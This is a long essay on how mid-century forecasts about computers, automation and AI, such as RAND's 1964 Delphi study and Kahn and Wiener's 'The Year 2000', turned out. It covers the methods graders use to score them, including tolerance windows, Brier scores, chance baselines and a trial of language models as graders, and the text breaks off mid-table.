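# How twentieth-century predictions about computers, automation and AI turned out, and which forecasting methods did better than chance

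## Who made the predictions, and by what methods

Futures studies is the organised study of possible and likely futures. It became a profession in the 1950s and 1960s, especially in the United States, and regularly covered computers. From the 1950s to the 1990s, research institutes, expert panels, AI researchers and popular authors published hundreds of predictions, with dates, about computers, automation (using machines to do work that people did before) and artificial intelligence. Most of those dates have passed, so we can compare the predictions with what happened. This is difficult because many predictions are vague, and a score means little unless we know how well guessing would have done. It also matters how each forecaster made a prediction and who it was for.

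### From RAND to a profession

Technology forecasting is more than a century old, but it began to develop into a structured discipline only after the Second World War, according to the National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010). The motive was military. In 1945 a committee under Theodore von Kármán surveyed wartime technology for the US Army Air Forces and suggested future research. The Council calls the committee's report, *Toward New Horizons*, arguably the start of modern technology forecasting. RAND, a research organisation that served the Air Force, followed in the late 1940s. Rejeski and Olson, in *Has Futurism Failed?*, attribute the demand for new methods to the long development times of weapons, which forced planners to judge an enemy's capabilities decades ahead.

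Two of those methods came from RAND. Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist, wrote scenarios, which are accounts of possible futures, to confront military planners with the outcomes of their decisions. Olaf Helmer and colleagues developed the Delphi survey, a way of questioning a panel of experts. Gordon and Helmer published the best-known early Delphi in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964), where they admitted to a "near-vacuum" of tested techniques for long-range forecasting. But elsewhere Helmer promised a theory that would let people handle social and political problems "as confidently as we do with problems in physics and chemistry", a promise the historian Jenny Andersson quotes with scepticism in *The Great Future Debate and the Struggle for the World* (2012).

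The move to civilian forecasting took only a few years. Kahn co-founded the Hudson Institute in 1961 and by the middle of the decade was turning from nuclear war to the long-range future. In October 1965 the American Academy of Arts and Sciences created the Commission on the Year 2000, a group of thirty people led by the sociologist Daniel Bell and funded by the Carnegie Corporation. Its agenda included the social impact of the computer, according to the Academy's *Commission on the Year 2000*. The Commission asked Kahn, a member, to compile likely and possible developments as a starting point for its discussions. Kahn and his Hudson colleague Anthony Wiener responded with *The Year 2000* (1967), the book that later graders have examined most closely. A shorter version appeared the same year in the Commission's first report, *Toward the Year 2000* (1967), a special issue of the Academy's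 journal, *Daedalus*.

The World Future Society dates from 1966, and its magazine, *The Futurist*, ran from 1967 to 2015, according to De Programmatica Ipsum's *The Best Way To Predict The Future* (2025). Helmer left RAND and in 1968 co-founded the Institute for the Future. The institute's *Our Future History* presents Delphi panels as the replacement for the "haphazard intuitive gambles" of isolated futurists. Rejeski and Olson place the peak of American futurism in 1980, when a World Future Society assembly set an attendance record that still stood when they wrote. After that, the Reagan administration lost interest in public planning, critics pointed to failed prophecies such as the coming "leisure society", and many of the field's founders died.

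### What the clients wanted

Gordon and Helmer noted that governments were already planning schools, cities, weapons and space travel ten to fifty years ahead, and that such plans involve assumptions about the future, even if nobody writes them down. Since planners would rely on intuition anyway, they argued, it was better to collect it systematically, and from experts. Their argument depends only on the premise that organised judgement beats a casual guess. In 1964 nobody had shown this for forecasts that far ahead, and the two men did not claim that their panels' dates were reliable.

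Politicians used forecasts for more immediate purposes. Daniel Patrick Moynihan, later a US senator, told the Commission that the Democratic Party had drawn up its 1960 platform as a list of ideas with no thought of cost. The drafters of the 1964 platform had economic projections, which showed about 5.5 billion dollars a year available to spend. Congress went further in the 1970s, and by 1975 its research service had a Futures Research Group of five analysts.

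Companies and agencies bought studies on narrower questions. The earliest numbered reports in the Institute for the Future's archive are a four-volume study of employee benefits for the chemical company DuPont, one volume of which is a Delphi survey, and a summary of forecasting methods for Connecticut. IBM and GUIDE, an association of IBM customers, wanted to know what data processing would look like in 1985, and *Study of Advanced Applications* (Wylie, 1971) reports the results of their Delphi survey. For a study of aeronautics, NASA obtained a report from Hudson on world trends to the end of the century, *Domestic and World Trends (1980-2000) Affecting the Future of Aviation* (Friedman, Overholt and colleagues, 1975). Planners at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell adopted Kahn's scenarios to prepare for several possible futures. Rejeski and Olson credit the exercise with the company's decision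 to diversify its oil supply before the embargo of 1973–74.

Most of these clients wanted to be better prepared, and defenders of the field have long argued that forecasts should be judged by how well they serve that purpose. The National Research Council considers a forecast successful if the decisions based on it turn out better than they would have without it. *The Utility of Long-Term Forecasting*, a paper from the 1970s, similarly argues that forecasts are often unavoidably inaccurate but can help a planner separate genuine uncertainty from the avoidable kind.

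Judging a forecast by whether it improved a decision is reasonable but almost impossible. In his paper for the Commission on whether social predictions can be evaluated, Fred Charles Iklé gave the example of a person who tosses a coin to choose between a Chrysler and a Ford. The buyer will never know for sure how the other car would have served. Similarly, a ministry that followed a forecast in 1970 cannot rerun its decision without the forecast. Graders have therefore mostly measured accuracy, because they can check decades later whether a dated event took place, though clients were seldom paying for accuracy alone.

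### The families of method

**Expert panels.** In a Delphi survey, members answer anonymously over several rounds and see the group's answers between rounds. For the 1964 study, RAND approached about 150 people. Of the 82 who replied, 42 were RAND staff or consultants, which made the panels less representative of experts in general. The automation panel predicted dates for 25 developments, including automatic libraries, household robots and a machine that would understand a standard IQ test and score above 150.

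**Scenarios and lists.** A scenario is a written account of one possible future, built by reasoning and usually offered alongside others. A list is a set of developments that the author expects by a common date. Kahn and Wiener published both, but a grader can check only the list item by item. Their scenarios concerned the balance of power among nations. Their list of one hundred technical innovations included "pervasive business use of computers" and home computers to run the household.

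**Unaided individual judgement** is one person saying what he or she expects. The National Research Council notes that it is nicknamed "genius forecast" and warns that it is particularly open to bias. Glenn Seaborg, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, used this method when he told a women's political club that housewives of the year 2000 would probably have a robot maid, shaped like a box with one large eye on top. The AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell also used it in 1958, when they predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years.

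**Trend extrapolation** means continuing a measured series of past values into the future. The most famous case in computing is Moore's law. In 1965 the engineer Gordon Moore noted how fast the number of components on a chip was doubling and extended the trend to 1975. Time's *The Futurists* (1966) described extrapolation as the basic tool of forecasting. Bell agreed that most forecasting consisted of it, but distrusted it for anything more than a bare baseline. Its weakness is that a trend lasts only as long as its causes do. Roger Revelle, an oceanographer on the Commission, recalled a 1935 projection that the United States would have 165 million people by 1990. By 1965 it already had about 190 million. The projection assumed that the low birth rates of the 1930s would continue, and its organiser had pointed this out, but according to Revelle everybody took the figure and ignored the condition.

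To forecast with a **computer model**, the forecaster specifies how several quantities affect one another and has a computer calculate the consequences. The best-known example is *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 report to the Club of Rome, which predicted that population and industry would collapse within a century if trends continued. Such models dealt more with economies and resources than with computers. When Revelle asked at the Commission whether anybody had tested social or economic models by "hindcast", checking them against a past whose outcome was known, the first reply offered the Declaration of Independence as a fruitful political model.

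### Calculated numbers and judged numbers

A forecasting method is quantitative if it calculates the forecast from data, and qualitative if it relies on judgement, discussion or narrative, whether the forecast is a number or a sentence. Readers can easily mistake a judgement expressed as a percentage for a calculation, because a percentage looks like the result of a measurement.

RAND's 1964 panel on war put the chance of another major war at 10 per cent within ten years and 25 per cent within twenty-five. Both figures are medians of the respondents' opinions, and so are still opinions, not calculations from a series of data. The panel on population shows the difference between judged and calculated forecasts more plainly, because Gordon and Helmer drew its forecast on the same chart as a straightforward extrapolation of past growth. The middle half of the panel's estimates lay entirely below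 the extrapolated curve.

Kahn and Wiener explained that they stated odds to show how sure they were, and normally not because they had calculated a probability. They used exact figures "to improve precision in communication". Muehlhauser (2016) reproduces both passages in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*. The practice is sensible, because "five to one" is more specific than "likely" and gives a later grader something to check.

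A conclusion could also be stated in words but drawn from measured data. In 1961, when unemployment was high, many Americans feared that automation would destroy jobs wholesale. Moynihan, who had since served in the Labor Department, told the Commission that the government's labour statisticians saw no sign of this in their productivity figures, and that they turned out to know more than the alarmists.

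Many forecasts mix calculation with judgment, since someone has to choose which series to extend, what curve to fit and when to expect it to bend. Kahn and Wiener noted that a "naive" projection gave a world population of about 7.2 billion in 2000, but they preferred 6.4 billion after allowing for other things they thought they knew. A workable test of whether a forecast is mainly calculation is whether a second person, given the same data and rule, would arrive at the same forecast. A second person extending Moore's curve would come close, whereas a second panel of experts may well give a different date from the first. A grader who classes every prediction containing a figure as "quantitative" will attribute the hits and misses of educated guesses to calculation.

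### "We do not predict"

Many of these forecasters denied that they were predicting anything. The editor of Daedalus wrote that the Commission aimed less to predict than to suggest "alternative futures" among which people could choose. Bell held that no reliable methods of prediction existed, even for technology. Gordon and Helmer defined forecasting as mapping out possible futures rather than predicting a single one. In *Prospects of Technological Progress*, Helmer (1967) said that making forecasts was not his main purpose, but he offered some for the year 2000 as illustration. Kahn and Wiener wrote that their book was not "an attempt to 'predict' any particular aspect of the future".

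Kahn and Wiener built their main scenarios around a "surprise-free projection", the future that follows if current tendencies continue and nothing dramatic intervenes. They insisted that this future was not likely. It might be the most probable of a thousand possible futures and still have a chance of well under one in a hundred. If the world of 2000 failed to match it, that alone does not show that they were wrong.

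But the defence does not cover everything they published, because they also published dated lists with degrees of confidence. The version in Daedalus introduces the hundred innovations as areas where innovation "will almost certainly occur" before the end of the century. In the book, as Muehlhauser points out, the authors said they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the hundred estimates. They called a further 25 developments "even money bets, give or take a factor of five", and named ten more that they did not believe would happen by 2000. Two people who sort 135 developments by their chance of arriving before a given year are making predictions, however they describe them in the preface. Muehlhauser applies the disclaimer to the large scenarios and not to the specific technical claims. He grants that he may be misreading what the authors intended, but his reading fits the text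 better than exempting everything would.

Other forecasters who said they were not making predictions also gave dates for what they expected. Gordon and Helmer used the chapter headings "Automation predictions" and "Predicted progress in space". Bell, in the same essay in which he disowned prediction, expected a national computer utility by 2000, with tens of thousands of terminals in homes and offices. Andersson calls the claim that futurists were not in the business of prediction "not entirely truthful". Kahn said at a Commission meeting that someone who only describes a future and gets it wrong bears less responsibility than someone who recommended a policy. That may be a fair reason to judge a forecaster less harshly, but the forecast can still be checked against what happened.

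The table lists some of the main predictions about computing, automation and AI from the period. The last entry is by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who made forecasts for specific years in his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*.

| Author | Year | Method | Target date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell | 1958 | Individual judgement by AI researchers | 1968 |
| Gordon and Helmer, automation panel | 1964 | Delphi survey | A separate date for each item, over about fifty years |
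| Moore | 1965 | Trend extrapolation | 1975 |
| Kahn and Wiener, *The Year 2000* | 1967 | List based on the authors' judgement | 2000 |
| Bell, in Daedalus | 1967 | Individual judgement | 2000 |
| Wylie, for GUIDE and IBM | 1971 | Delphi survey | 1985 |
| Kurzweil | 1999 | Trend curves combined with individual judgement | 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099 |

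## How an old prediction is turned into a score

To score an old prediction, a grader makes a series of decisions, each of which can raise or lower the result. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, graded forecasts of ten or more years and recorded these decisions in unusual detail. Mullins, an engineer at the consultancy Bryce Space and Technology, did the work for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that wanted to know which forecasts to consider when awarding grants. The study comes with a spreadsheet of evidence and verdicts, so a reader can trace a prediction from its source to the final count.

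### Choosing documents and extracting predictions

The grader first chooses which predictions to grade, and the easiest way is to pick memorable ones. Bauman's *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, a short RAND retrospective, recalls a 1964 panellist who expected intelligent apes and cetaceans to do menial work, and notes that militaries were already training marine mammals at the time. Bauman also lists gravity control among the misses. Such examples give no hit rate, because nobody has counted the other predictions. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, finds that most arguments on the subject rely on examples chosen this way, with optimists listing forecasts that look prescient and pessimists listing embarrassing ones.

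Mullins worked from whole documents instead. The foundation selected seventeen, partly for their analytical rigour, and one was excluded because it only cited other people's forecasts. The remaining sixteen include RAND's 1964 study and *The Year 2000*. Using whole documents removes the temptation to pick only predictions that came true, but documents selected for rigour may not resemble the magazine articles and speeches in which many predictions about computers appeared.

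The next step is to extract every prediction, which takes some judgment. A sentence may contain two predictions, which Mullins counts separately, or a document may make the same prediction more than once. For example, a 1976 NASA report forecast in two places that satellites would be returning at least 10¹³ bits of image data a day in 2000. The spreadsheet lists each passage separately and marks both as misses, so one mistaken forecast counts twice.

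The grader then discards forecasts that cannot be scored. Mullins required a clear date that was at least ten years ahead and old enough to check, an identifiable method and reasonably specific language. Only 8 of the 769 extracted forecasts failed these tests, but the analysts had already left out many of the NASA report's forecasts because, according to a note in the spreadsheet, they were vague, used words such as "may" or "could", or came from charts. The final hit rate therefore covers only forecasts that were clear enough to grade, and it overstates forecasters' accuracy if they are vaguest about what they understand least.

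### Giving vague words a meaning

Mullins gave analysts fixed definitions so that they would all interpret a word the same way. "A few" means three, "several" means four to ten, "soon" means within five years and "significant" means more than 15 per cent. A statement that an event "will", "should" or is "likely" to happen counts as a forecast, but a statement that it "may" happen does not.

These rules make the grading consistent, but an author in 1967 may have meant something different by "significant". The rules also treat "likely" and "will" as equal, so a cautious author is marked down as much for a wrong prediction as a confident one.

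A forecast's meaning is often clearer in the full original document than in its summary. Mullins discusses a RAND forecast that by 1984 soldiers would have a lightweight, rocket-type personal weapon, and points out that the bazooka had fitted this description since 1942. That phrase comes from a summary chapter. In the weapons panel's own list, Gordon and Helmer describe a cheap, silent weapon with plastic projectiles that the user lights with a match and fires singly or in groups. A grader who extracts only the summary would miss this fuller description, which does not fit the bazooka.

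### Finding out whether and when it happened

Realisation, meaning whether the event has happened at all, also depends on wording. Mullins accepts that flying cars existed by 2010, since somebody had built one, but a forecast that they would be commonplace by then has not come true. The analysts looked for at least two independent sources for each forecast and averaged the years when two sources differed slightly. A senior analyst checked their work. The analysts also rated how much interpretation each verdict had needed, and judged that 41 per cent of the forecasts had needed a moderate amount or a lot.

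They reached a verdict on 435 of the 761 usable forecasts, or 57 per cent. They lacked either the time or good enough evidence to judge the other 326, a far larger loss than the eight rejected for vagueness. Mullins counted 152 hits among the 435. If all the unverified forecasts had been misses, the hit rate over the full 761 would be 20 per cent, and if all had been hits, it would be 63 per cent. Neither extreme is plausible, but we don't know where between them the true rate lies. The unverified forecasts probably differ from the verified ones, because newspapers record the date of a famous success, whereas it can take a long search to establish that something never happened.

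### The tolerance window and the temporal error

Few events arrive in exactly the predicted year, so the grader allows a tolerance window. Mullins set the margin on either side of the predicted date at 30 per cent of the time between the forecast and that date. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 is a hit if the event came between 1997 and 2003. One made in 1964 for 2000 has a margin of 10.8 years (0.3 × 36), so its window runs from 1989 to 2010. If the forecaster gave a range of years, that range is the window.

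The percentage margin within which a prediction counts as a hit is arbitrary. A wider margin produces more hits, but it also helps a random guesser. Mullins calculated that a random guesser's hit rate rises from 8 to 21 per cent when the margin grows from 10 to 30 per cent.

An event can also miss the window by happening too early, which is a problem for predictions that use the word "by". In ordinary English, a prediction that something will exist by 2000 is correct if it appears in 1975. The lexicon treats "by 2000" as a forecast for the year 2000, so an arrival in 1975 counts as a miss. That is reasonable for measuring how well forecasters can time events, but harsh for measuring whether they foresaw them.

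The temporal error measures timing directly:

temporal error = year the event happened − year predicted

An event predicted for 1990 that happened in 1987 has an error of −3, which means the forecaster was too pessimistic about how soon it would happen. A positive error means the forecaster was too optimistic. The average signed error shows whether a group of forecasters tended to predict dates that were too early or too late. One forecast ten years early and one ten years late average to zero, so the average absolute error is needed to show how far off the forecasts were.

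A forecast of an event that never happened has no temporal error, so the average error excludes the worst failures. Only 19 of the 61 expert-panel forecasts that Mullins verified counted towards that average. Mullins also removed twelve forecasts with errors of more than 23 years before running the statistical tests. All twelve were misses, but leaving them out raises the overall hit rate by only about one percentage point. One of them was made in 1964 for 1984 and has a realisation date of 1942, the same dates as the supposed bazooka.

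### Two RAND sentences from 1964

Muehlhauser gives two of RAND's predictions as examples of wording too loose to judge. The first was that a central data storage facility "with wide access for general or specialized information retrieval" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The second was that automation would have advanced by 2000 to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines".

The data store prediction is hard to score because "wide access" is vague. Muehlhauser asks whether it means thousands of people, millions or billions. Online literature databases such as MEDLINE, which opened in 1971, had thousands of users during the 1970s. In France, millions of homes had a Minitel terminal for looking up telephone numbers and other information by the late 1980s. The internet passed a billion users in about 2005, but a strict grader might still reject it because it is hardly a central store.

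The prediction about machines is hard to score because "high-IQ" is ambiguous. Muehlhauser wonders whether a machine that excels at chess would qualify, or one that does well on IQ tests and at nothing else. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, but by 2010, when the prediction window ended, no machine had passed RAND's own test, a score above 150 on a standard IQ test.

| Prediction | Reading | When it came true | Verdict | Temporal error in years |
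|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data store, 1971–1991 | Thousands of users | 1970s | Hit | −10 to −2 |
| Data store, 1971–1991 | Millions of users | Late 1980s | Hit | +4 to +8 |
| Data store, 1971–1991 | A billion users | About 2005 | Miss | About +24 |
| High-IQ machines, 2000 | Beats the best human at chess | 1997 | Hit | −3 |
| High-IQ machines, 2000 | Scores above 150 on an IQ test | After 2010 | Miss | More than +10 |

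The errors for the data store forecast are measured from 1981, the midpoint of the range, as Mullins's rules require. If the forecast is read as requiring a billion users, the error is so large that the same rules would exclude the forecast as an outlier.

Even the dates need interpreting. Gordon and Helmer asked each panellist for the year by which an event had an even chance of happening, and published the middle half of the answers. For reliable weather forecasts, the middle half ran from 1972 to 1988, and the median was 1975. The version that Muehlhauser quotes from the spreadsheet says that such forecasts "will be in use between 1972 and 1988", and the range for the data store has the same origin. But the panel did not predict that the event would fall inside the range, and half its members gave an even-chance year outside it. The midpoint of the weather range is 1980, five years after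 the median, so using the midpoint instead of the median shifts the temporal error by five years.

The second sentence also has a more precise earlier version. The automation panel first answered a question about computers becoming the most significant intelligence on earth, and at least a quarter of the answers were "never". Gordon and Helmer then replaced it with the IQ test, and the median answer became 1995. In the last round they explained that the machine only had to respond to questions printed in English, perhaps with diagrams. The median moved to 1990, and the upper end of the middle half fell from 2025 to 2000. Some of this movement may have come from seeing the other members' answers, but the wording clearly mattered.

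A grader who knows this history should use the IQ test and the panel's date of 1990, and record a miss. A grader who kept the chess reading but used the panel's date would still record a hit, just inside a window that closes in 1997. But the temporal error would change from −3 to +7, making the forecaster seem too optimistic rather than slightly too cautious.

Gordon and Helmer admitted that perhaps a majority of their questions were ambiguous, and that they had sometimes asked for the date of something that was bound to develop gradually. Access to the data store, for example, became "wide" gradually, so no research can date it to a single year.

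### Other ways to award the points

Some graders mark a prediction right or wrong by whether the event happened within a set window of time, which suits events with a definite date. Graders have also used rules that leave more room for judgement.

One way to score old predictions is to have a panel rate each one and average the ratings. Open Philanthropy (2017) describes the scale that Albright's panel used for the hundred innovations in *The Year 2000*. Among predictions that had come true, a remarkable one scored 1 ("Bingo") and a good one scored 2 ("Okay"). The other ratings were 3 ("Not Yet"), 4 ("Oops") and 5 ("What?", as in "what were they thinking?"). A prediction counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower.

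This scale measures both whether the event happened and how impressive it was to foresee it. Averaging the judges' ratings can also give odd results. If three of four judges say "Okay" and the fourth says "Not Yet", the average is 2.25 and the prediction fails. If three say "Bingo" and the fourth says "What?", the average is exactly 2 and the prediction passes, although the judges disagree far more. Coefficient Giving, as the foundation is now called, concedes that averaging ranks is technically improper but guesses that it made little difference to the overall result.

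Arb Research graded predictions by three science-fiction writers, giving 2 points for one that was clearly right, 1 for an ambiguous case or near miss and 0 for one that was clearly wrong. The middle grade records doubt, but it also gives vague predictions half marks. Ten predictions, of which four are right, four ambiguous and two wrong, would earn 12 points out of 20, or 60 per cent. The score would be 67 per cent if the grader left out the ambiguous ones and 40 per cent if the grader counted them as wrong. Two studies could therefore agree on every individual prediction and still report very different totals.

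Partial credit suits predictions of a quantity. Mullins gives the example of a forecast that solar cells would reach 40 per cent efficiency by 2005. The true figure was 36 per cent, and the analysts recorded the forecast as partly realised. But the hit rate counts such a forecast the same as one that was wrong by a factor of ten. Reporting the size of the error would make more sense for quantities.

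### Why old predictions rarely get a Brier score

None of these rules takes account of how sure the forecaster was. The usual measure for forecasts stated as probabilities is the Brier score:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, p is the probability the forecaster gave each event, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The best possible score is 0 and the worst is 1.

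Suppose two people each make ten predictions, and five of each person's ten come true. The first person gave every prediction a probability of 90 per cent. Each hit scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each miss scores (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, so the average is 0.41. The second person gave every prediction a probability of 50 per cent and scores 0.25. Their hit rates are identical, but the first person scores worse because they were badly overconfident.

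The Brier score is also a proper score, which means that forecasters do best by stating what they believe. Someone who believes that an event has probability q, but reports p, can expect a penalty of (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster cannot change the second term, and the first is smallest when p equals q. A hit rate lacks this property, and forecasters can raise theirs by making only safe predictions.

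Most old predictions have no p to put into the formula. Muehlhauser finds that long-range forecasters often didn't indicate how confident they were, or used words such as "likely", which different people take to mean very different probabilities. A grader could turn "likely" into 70 per cent, but the score would then depend partly on the grader's choice.

RAND's panel on war is an exception, because it gave probabilities of 10 and 25 per cent. If "a major war" means a third world war, none happened in either forecast period, so the Brier scores are 0.01 and 0.0625. Those are good scores, but two overlapping forecasts of one event are too few to judge a panel. Brier scores don't help in judging the even-chance dates for inventions either, because a 50 per cent forecast scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens. A grader can only check whether about half of the events had happened by their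 median dates.

Gordon and Helmer did collect better data. In one round they asked panellists for the probability that each invention would arrive in each of several periods, and later they asked some panels for the year by which an event was 90 per cent likely. That year was typically 1.8 times as far away as the even-chance year, so an event with an even chance by 1984 would be 90 per cent likely by 2000. Forecasts at 90 per cent can be scored properly, but for inventions the main results give only the spread of even-chance dates.

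Scoring is much easier when the organisers plan for it. Brown's *An Experiment in Probabilistic Forecasting* describes a RAND exercise in July 1970 in which 31 people forecast quantities for the following December. Almost all managed to answer in probabilities, but the true values tended to fall in the tails of their distributions, which suggests they were overconfident. More recently, RAND published 409 questions on a public forecasting platform, now closed, scored 298 of them and ranked users by a relative Brier score.

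### Seven obstacles, and which of them a grader can remove

Muehlhauser set out to learn from past forecasting exercises how far to trust long-range forecasts, and concluded that they could teach very little, for seven reasons:

1. Many forecasts are too imprecise to judge.
2. Even for a precise forecast, the facts needed to check it may be hard to find.
3. Forecasters rarely put a number on their confidence.
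4. There is usually no naive baseline or chance baseline to compare with, so nobody knows how difficult the forecasts were.
5. Forecasters had weak or unclear incentives to be accurate.
6. Few studies can show what caused one set of forecasts to be better than another.
7. Past exercises may differ too much from the forecasts that a reader wants to make today.

Better grading can reduce the first obstacle, vague wording. Sometimes the source defines a term a few pages away from the prediction, as with the IQ test and the match-lit rockets. If it doesn't, the grader can judge the prediction under each reasonable reading, and the vagueness is harmless if the verdicts all agree. But if the panel's members never settled what they meant by "wide access", nobody can discover its meaning now.

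More research can also fill in missing facts, up to a limit. A 1967 forecast put the US population aged 14 and over at about 232 million by 2000. Muehlhauser reports that the two available sources for the actual number gave substantially different figures, and one counted people from the age of 15. If nobody collected the right figure at the time, the grader has to estimate it.

Better baselines are the most promising way to improve the scoring. The NASA report also forecast that more data would be returned from space between 1975 and 2000 than in 1974. Mullins's spreadsheet marks this as fully realised and counts it as much as any other hit. A difficulty rating would show that it was trivial. Where a series of past values exists, the grader can also check whether the forecast was more accurate than a straight-line extension of the series. The grader cannot go back and ask ordinary educated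 people in 1964 what they expected, though Muehlhauser would like to see that comparison too.

A chance baseline is easiest to calculate if the question has a fixed set of answers. For example, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked experts whether a country's borders would expand, contract or stay the same, so a random guesser would be right a third of the time. Most old predictions have no such list. Mullins constructed a substitute, but Muehlhauser finds it unconvincing.

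The grader cannot remove the other four obstacles. A forecaster who gave no probability in 1967 cannot supply one now, and no one can add an incentive after the event. Muehlhauser found no sign that the people behind the best-known studies, or their funders, ever went back to check the results. To find out what made some forecasts better, the organisers would have had to assign methods to forecasters at random, or at least apply several methods to the same questions. In Mullins's sample, nearly all the expert-panel forecasts come from the 1964 RAND study, so a poor score could reflect the method, those particular experts or the questions they faced. Even a perfect score would not show whether a record from the 1960s applies to a forecast made today, because that depends on how the two situations compare.

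### Language models as graders

Grading by hand is slow. The Arb Research study took about eight person-weeks, five of them spent collecting the texts. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Jonny Spicer tested whether language models could do two of the later steps, extracting the predictions and scoring them.

The test used a newspaper article by the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov, in which Arb's readers had found 14 predictions. Spicer first tried OpenAI's GPT-4o, but the number of predictions it extracted varied from 6 to 17 between runs, even on settings meant to keep the output constant. The number varied less, from 12 to 17, with OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons before it answers. Spicer then had the extracted predictions scored on Arb's scale of 2, 1 and 0, and used another model call to match them to the predictions Arb's readers had found.

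In the run that Spicer reports as typical, the model produced 15 predictions, and these matched 10 of Arb's 14. Seven of those ten received the same score, so the model matched both the prediction and the score for half of the human set.

The model missed two predictions about fertility, one about a space station and one about a return to the Moon. Spicer suspects that it left out the fertility predictions because the instructions asked only for predictions about technology, and that it merged the other two with similar statements about space. Both explanations concern what counts as one prediction, which human graders also disagree about.

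Ten matched predictions from one article are a small sample. Spicer had also adjusted the instructions several times to bring the model's generally harsher scores closer to Arb's, so the agreement is partly a result of that tuning. Nor does agreement with Arb's readers show that the model's scores were right, since the readers may have been wrong. Both models date from 2024 and their successors are much more capable, so a repeat today would probably go better.

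A more capable AI grader will not be able to tell what Asimov meant by an ambiguous phrase, but if it made grading quicker, researchers could score every prediction under several readings and publish the range. A human team that spends eight weeks grading under one reading seldom has time to do that.

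## Which methods did better than a random guess

Mullins recorded the method behind each of the 435 verified forecasts and whether the forecast came true on time. Extrapolations of measured trends did best, with 48 per cent hits, and the expert panel did worst, with 16 per cent. This gap doesn't by itself show that extrapolating from data works better than asking experts, because random guesses would also have scored some hits, and the methods' forecasts came from different documents and covered different subjects.

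### Hit rates and timing errors

The table covers the five methods with enough forecasts to compare. In qualitative trend analysis, experts judge where a development is heading instead of extending a measured series. The average errors include only events that happened and exclude the twelve outliers. A minus sign means events came earlier than forecast, on average.

| Method | Hits | Hit rate | Average absolute error in years | Average signed error in years |
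|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trends | 38 of 80 | 48% | 5.4 | +0.6 |
| Qualitative trends | 15 of 37 | 41% | 7.3 | −0.4 |
| Computer models | 41 of 109 | 38% | 5.0 | −1.4 |
| Scenarios | 40 of 133 | 30% | 6.7 | −0.8 |
| Expert panel | 10 of 61 | 16% | 10.1 | −6.3 |

Seven more forecasts combined several methods. All seven were hits, but they come from a single report on agriculture. Another eight relied on what Mullins calls source analysis, and only one of those was a hit.

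Some differences between methods are too large to attribute to chance, assuming each forecast is an independent trial. Mullins found that quantitative trends had a significantly higher hit rate than scenarios (p = 0.009) and the expert panel (p = 0.0001). Quantitative trends also had a higher hit rate than models and qualitative trends, but those differences were not significant.

The methods differ less clearly in timing error than Mullins concluded. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the average error was 4.25 to 6.58 years for quantitative trends and 5.09 to 8.39 years for scenarios. Mullins subtracted the lower limits from each other, then the upper limits, and got a difference of 0.84 to 1.81 years. Because that range excludes zero, Mullins concluded that quantitative trends were more precise. But the difference between two uncertain averages is more uncertain than either average.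 A standard calculation from the published means and variances gives a difference of −0.7 to 3.3 years, so there may be none. By the same calculation, only the expert panel's average error is clearly larger than that of quantitative trends, by between 1 and 8 years.

### Whether an event happens, and when

The company, then called the Tauri Group, had already compared methods in two studies for the US Defense Department. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) covers the first, which examined nine attributes of about 300 forecasts. In that study, only the method and the time horizon had a significant effect on accuracy. Shorter-term forecasts did better than longer-term ones, and quantitative methods did better than qualitative ones.

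Expert panels produced the most forecasts of events that eventually happened. Fye and colleagues concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen, and quantitative methods are best for predicting when. They also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than forecasts about other technologies, but they could not explain why from their data.

The second study, in 2012, was much larger. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), the team extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and verified 1,055 of them. Six of the eight methods reportedly did better than a random guess.

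The idea that experts know whether and data shows when is appealing, but the 2018 figures contradict it. A hit requires that the event happens and that it happens on time, so the hit rate is the product of two shares:

hit rate = share of events that happened × share of those that came on time

The next table works out both shares from the counts that Mullins used for the statistical tests, which leave out the twelve outliers.

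| Method | Events that happened | Of those, on time |
|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trends | 52 of 78 (67%) | 38 of 52 (73%) |
| Qualitative trends | 25 of 36 (69%) | 15 of 25 (60%) |
| Computer models | 63 of 107 (59%) | 41 of 63 (65%) |
| Scenarios | 64 of 128 (50%) | 40 of 64 (63%) |
| Expert panel | 19 of 58 (33%) | 10 of 19 (53%) |

The expert panel was the worst method at predicting both whether an event would happen and when, and it was weaker on whether. Only a third of the events it predicted happened, half the share for quantitative trends. When an event did happen, the panel had the timing right about half the time, not so far behind the other methods.

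Part of this contrast comes from what each method predicts. A growing population will eventually pass almost any figure a forecaster names, whereas a new kind of machine may never be built. Growth also keeps timing errors small. If a quantity grows by 2 per cent a year, a forecast that is 10 per cent too high comes true only about five years late. Methods used to predict growing quantities therefore have an advantage that has little to do with their quality.

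The expert panel's signed error is misleading for a related reason. It leaves out 39 of the panel's 58 events, which had not happened by the time of grading. The events it does count happened an average of six years earlier than predicted, which makes the panel look too cautious.

### The chance baseline

To find out how often a guesser would be right, Mullins needed a span of years in which an event might happen. The longest forecast in the sample looked 36 years ahead, and the largest error, after removing the outliers, was 23 years. Adding the two gives a span of 59 years. Mullins assumed that an event was equally likely to fall in any of those years. If the horizon is the number of years from the forecast to its target date, the target year and the 30 per cent margins around it give:

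window in years = 1 + 2 × 0.3 × horizon

chance of a hit = window ÷ 59

For a ten-year forecast, the window is 7 years wide and the chance of a hit is 12 per cent. The further ahead the forecast looks, the wider the window becomes:

| Horizon | Window | Chance of a hit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 7 years | 12% |
| 20 years | 13 years | 22% |
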